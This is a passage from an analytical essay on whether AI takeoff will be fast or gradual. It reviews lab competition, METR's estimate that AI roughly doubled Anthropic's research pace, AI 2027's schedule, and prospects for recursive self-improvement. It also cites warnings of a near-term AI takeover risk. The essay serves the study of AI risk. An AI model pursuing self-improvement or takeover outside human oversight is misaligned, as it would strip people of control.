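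Yudkowsky could reply that current models still lack some essential part of human thought and will improve very quickly once someone adds it. He and Soares suggest long-term memory as one candidate in their supplement. The evidence doesn't rule this out, but the possibility doesn't support his view until someone finds the missing part. Until then, his prediction is compatible with almost any amount of slow, uneven progress.

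### How close the leading developers are

No company has stayed far ahead of the others for long. Using Epoch's data, Globaia counted 12 times that the record on the Capabilities Index passed from one company to another after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Epoch's earlier table includes nine of these changes by June 2026, all among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4 held the record longest, for almost a year. Some changes may not have been real, because the scores were too close. For example, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the scores were uncertain by several points.

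The gaps were still small in late 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, a difference of less than three months of progress at the usual rate. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by 17 November Epoch had tested an OpenAI model that matched it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months further behind. Mantell and Stewart report that the best of them trails the leading private models by six or seven months in cybersecurity. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on the general index in July 2026, a level OpenAI had passed a little over four months earlier. An AI a few months behind the leader can still do serious damage. In Epoch's controlled test, an open-weight model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

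All this is evidence against a concentrated takeoff so far, but public scores don't cover the models that companies keep to themselves. A company could appear level with its rivals while using a much better AI internally. Computing power is also more concentrated than one would guess from the scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A Chinese developer might therefore build a model as good as an American one but be able to run far fewer copies of it as researchers.

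Once progress accelerates, the same lead in time also means a larger gap in capability, so the small gaps of 2026 might become large even if no rival slows down.

### AI's contribution to AI research

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In September, it said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, with human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic produced both figures itself and used its own models to rate who led the work. Neither figure measures how much faster research goes, and a programmer whose AI writes 80 percent of the code may spend the time saved checking it.

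In September, Anthropic also said it had not found a sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's own results on real research tasks were flat. At that point, companies had plenty of evidence that AI was doing more of the work, but little evidence that this led to better AI sooner.

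METR soon found stronger evidence of acceleration. Its researchers examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to interviews, internal data and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, with much uncertainty, but were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

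METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence than the companies' own claims, but outsiders can't fully check it. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic also supplied the underlying data. In informal polls, Anthropic employees had estimated that AI made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because the employees put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup is not the same as the whole company's.

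Epoch's public scores allow a rough independent check. The table compares the rise in points per year before and after autumn 2025. Both columns start with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and end with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The middle point is the best model available in autumn 2025, which is GPT-5 Pro in the column for all companies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the column for Anthropic.

| | Best model from any company | Anthropic's best model |
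|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to autumn 2025 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| Autumn 2025 to November 2026 | 21.8 | 24.4 |
| Increase in pace | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |

The figure for Anthropic matches the 1.9 times that METR calculated from the company's internal version of the index, although scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Part of Anthropic's gain was catching up, since it started the second period more than three points behind OpenAI. The frontier as a whole accelerated less. Epoch's revisions also raised some scores, including Astra's from 166 to 169. If the revisions account for three of the points gained since autumn 2025, the increases fall to about 1.3 and 1.7 times.

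METR said its estimate might be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, research could accelerate further as AI takes over more of it. METR had seen no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

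Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that it can plausibly attribute the change to AI. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already met it. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold and its range is wide, so the estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met it.

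A doubled pace is also not yet an intelligence explosion, because AI's contribution might stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimated earlier in 2026 that the feedback probably wasn't self-sustaining yet, and one estimate of the pace in October isn't enough to tell whether it is now.

The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an increase of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano, who had argued for years that takeoff would be gradual, now saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". His warning illustrates that a gradual takeoff can still be dangerous.

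### Whether *AI 2027* was on schedule

*AI 2027* is one of the few forecasts specific enough to compare with events. Mowshowitz judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's twofold increase put the world several months ahead of the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, now treats an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline.

That comparison covers only one part of the forecast, and METR's range is wide enough that there may be no lead. Being ahead of schedule in the first year is also weak evidence that progress will keep up in the second, when the scenario requires much faster progress. By September 2027, its leading company makes algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast as humans could alone. If METR's twofold increase in October 2026 is a fair starting point, the speedup would have to double about every ten weeks to reach that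 rate.

### Self-improvement by a single system

Almost nothing in the public evidence resembles recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Anthropic's researchers told METR that progress came mainly from people using AI as an assistant, with only early signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The feedback METR measured involved a whole company, including its staff, chips and many copies of its models.

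The closest report to recursive self-improvement is in Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, which says that GPT-6 Astra can usefully edit the weights of language models, the numbers they learn in training. This is a more direct way to change an AI than writing better training software. But recursive self-improvement would require the edited AI to make a better edit to itself, and then another.

AI also seems poor at a simpler kind of self-improvement, which is getting better at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. Epoch AI tested this with a complex board game, and *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that the models struggled to learn from experience. A system with this weakness could still help design its successor, but it would be badly suited to the role of Bostrom's seed AI.

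### Progress before AI matches human researchers

All these measurements come from a time when people still choose most of the experiments and decide what the results mean. Bostrom measured takeoff from the point when a machine matches human general ability, and the explosion that Davidson and others describe begins when AI can do all the work of human researchers. Their claims are mainly about what happens after those points.

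AI progress could be gradual until AI becomes a competent researcher and still end in a very fast takeoff. The number of AIs that could start work as researchers depends on the supply of chips, which is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. The longer AI takes to become a competent researcher, the more copies companies will be able to run when it does, and in that respect the takeoff would be more abrupt.

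Competition before AI does the research is also limited evidence about competition afterward. Three companies can stay within months of one another while they hire from the same pool of researchers and learn from one another's products. If AI does the research, a company can keep its best AI system secret and run as many copies as its chips allow.

Even after full automation, an explosion might be hard to recognise at first. If software efficiency first doubles in six months, it grows a thousandfold in about three years with a returns parameter of 1.2, but takes 27 years with one of 0.7. Since the first doubling takes six months in both cases, nobody could tell them apart at that point by pace alone.
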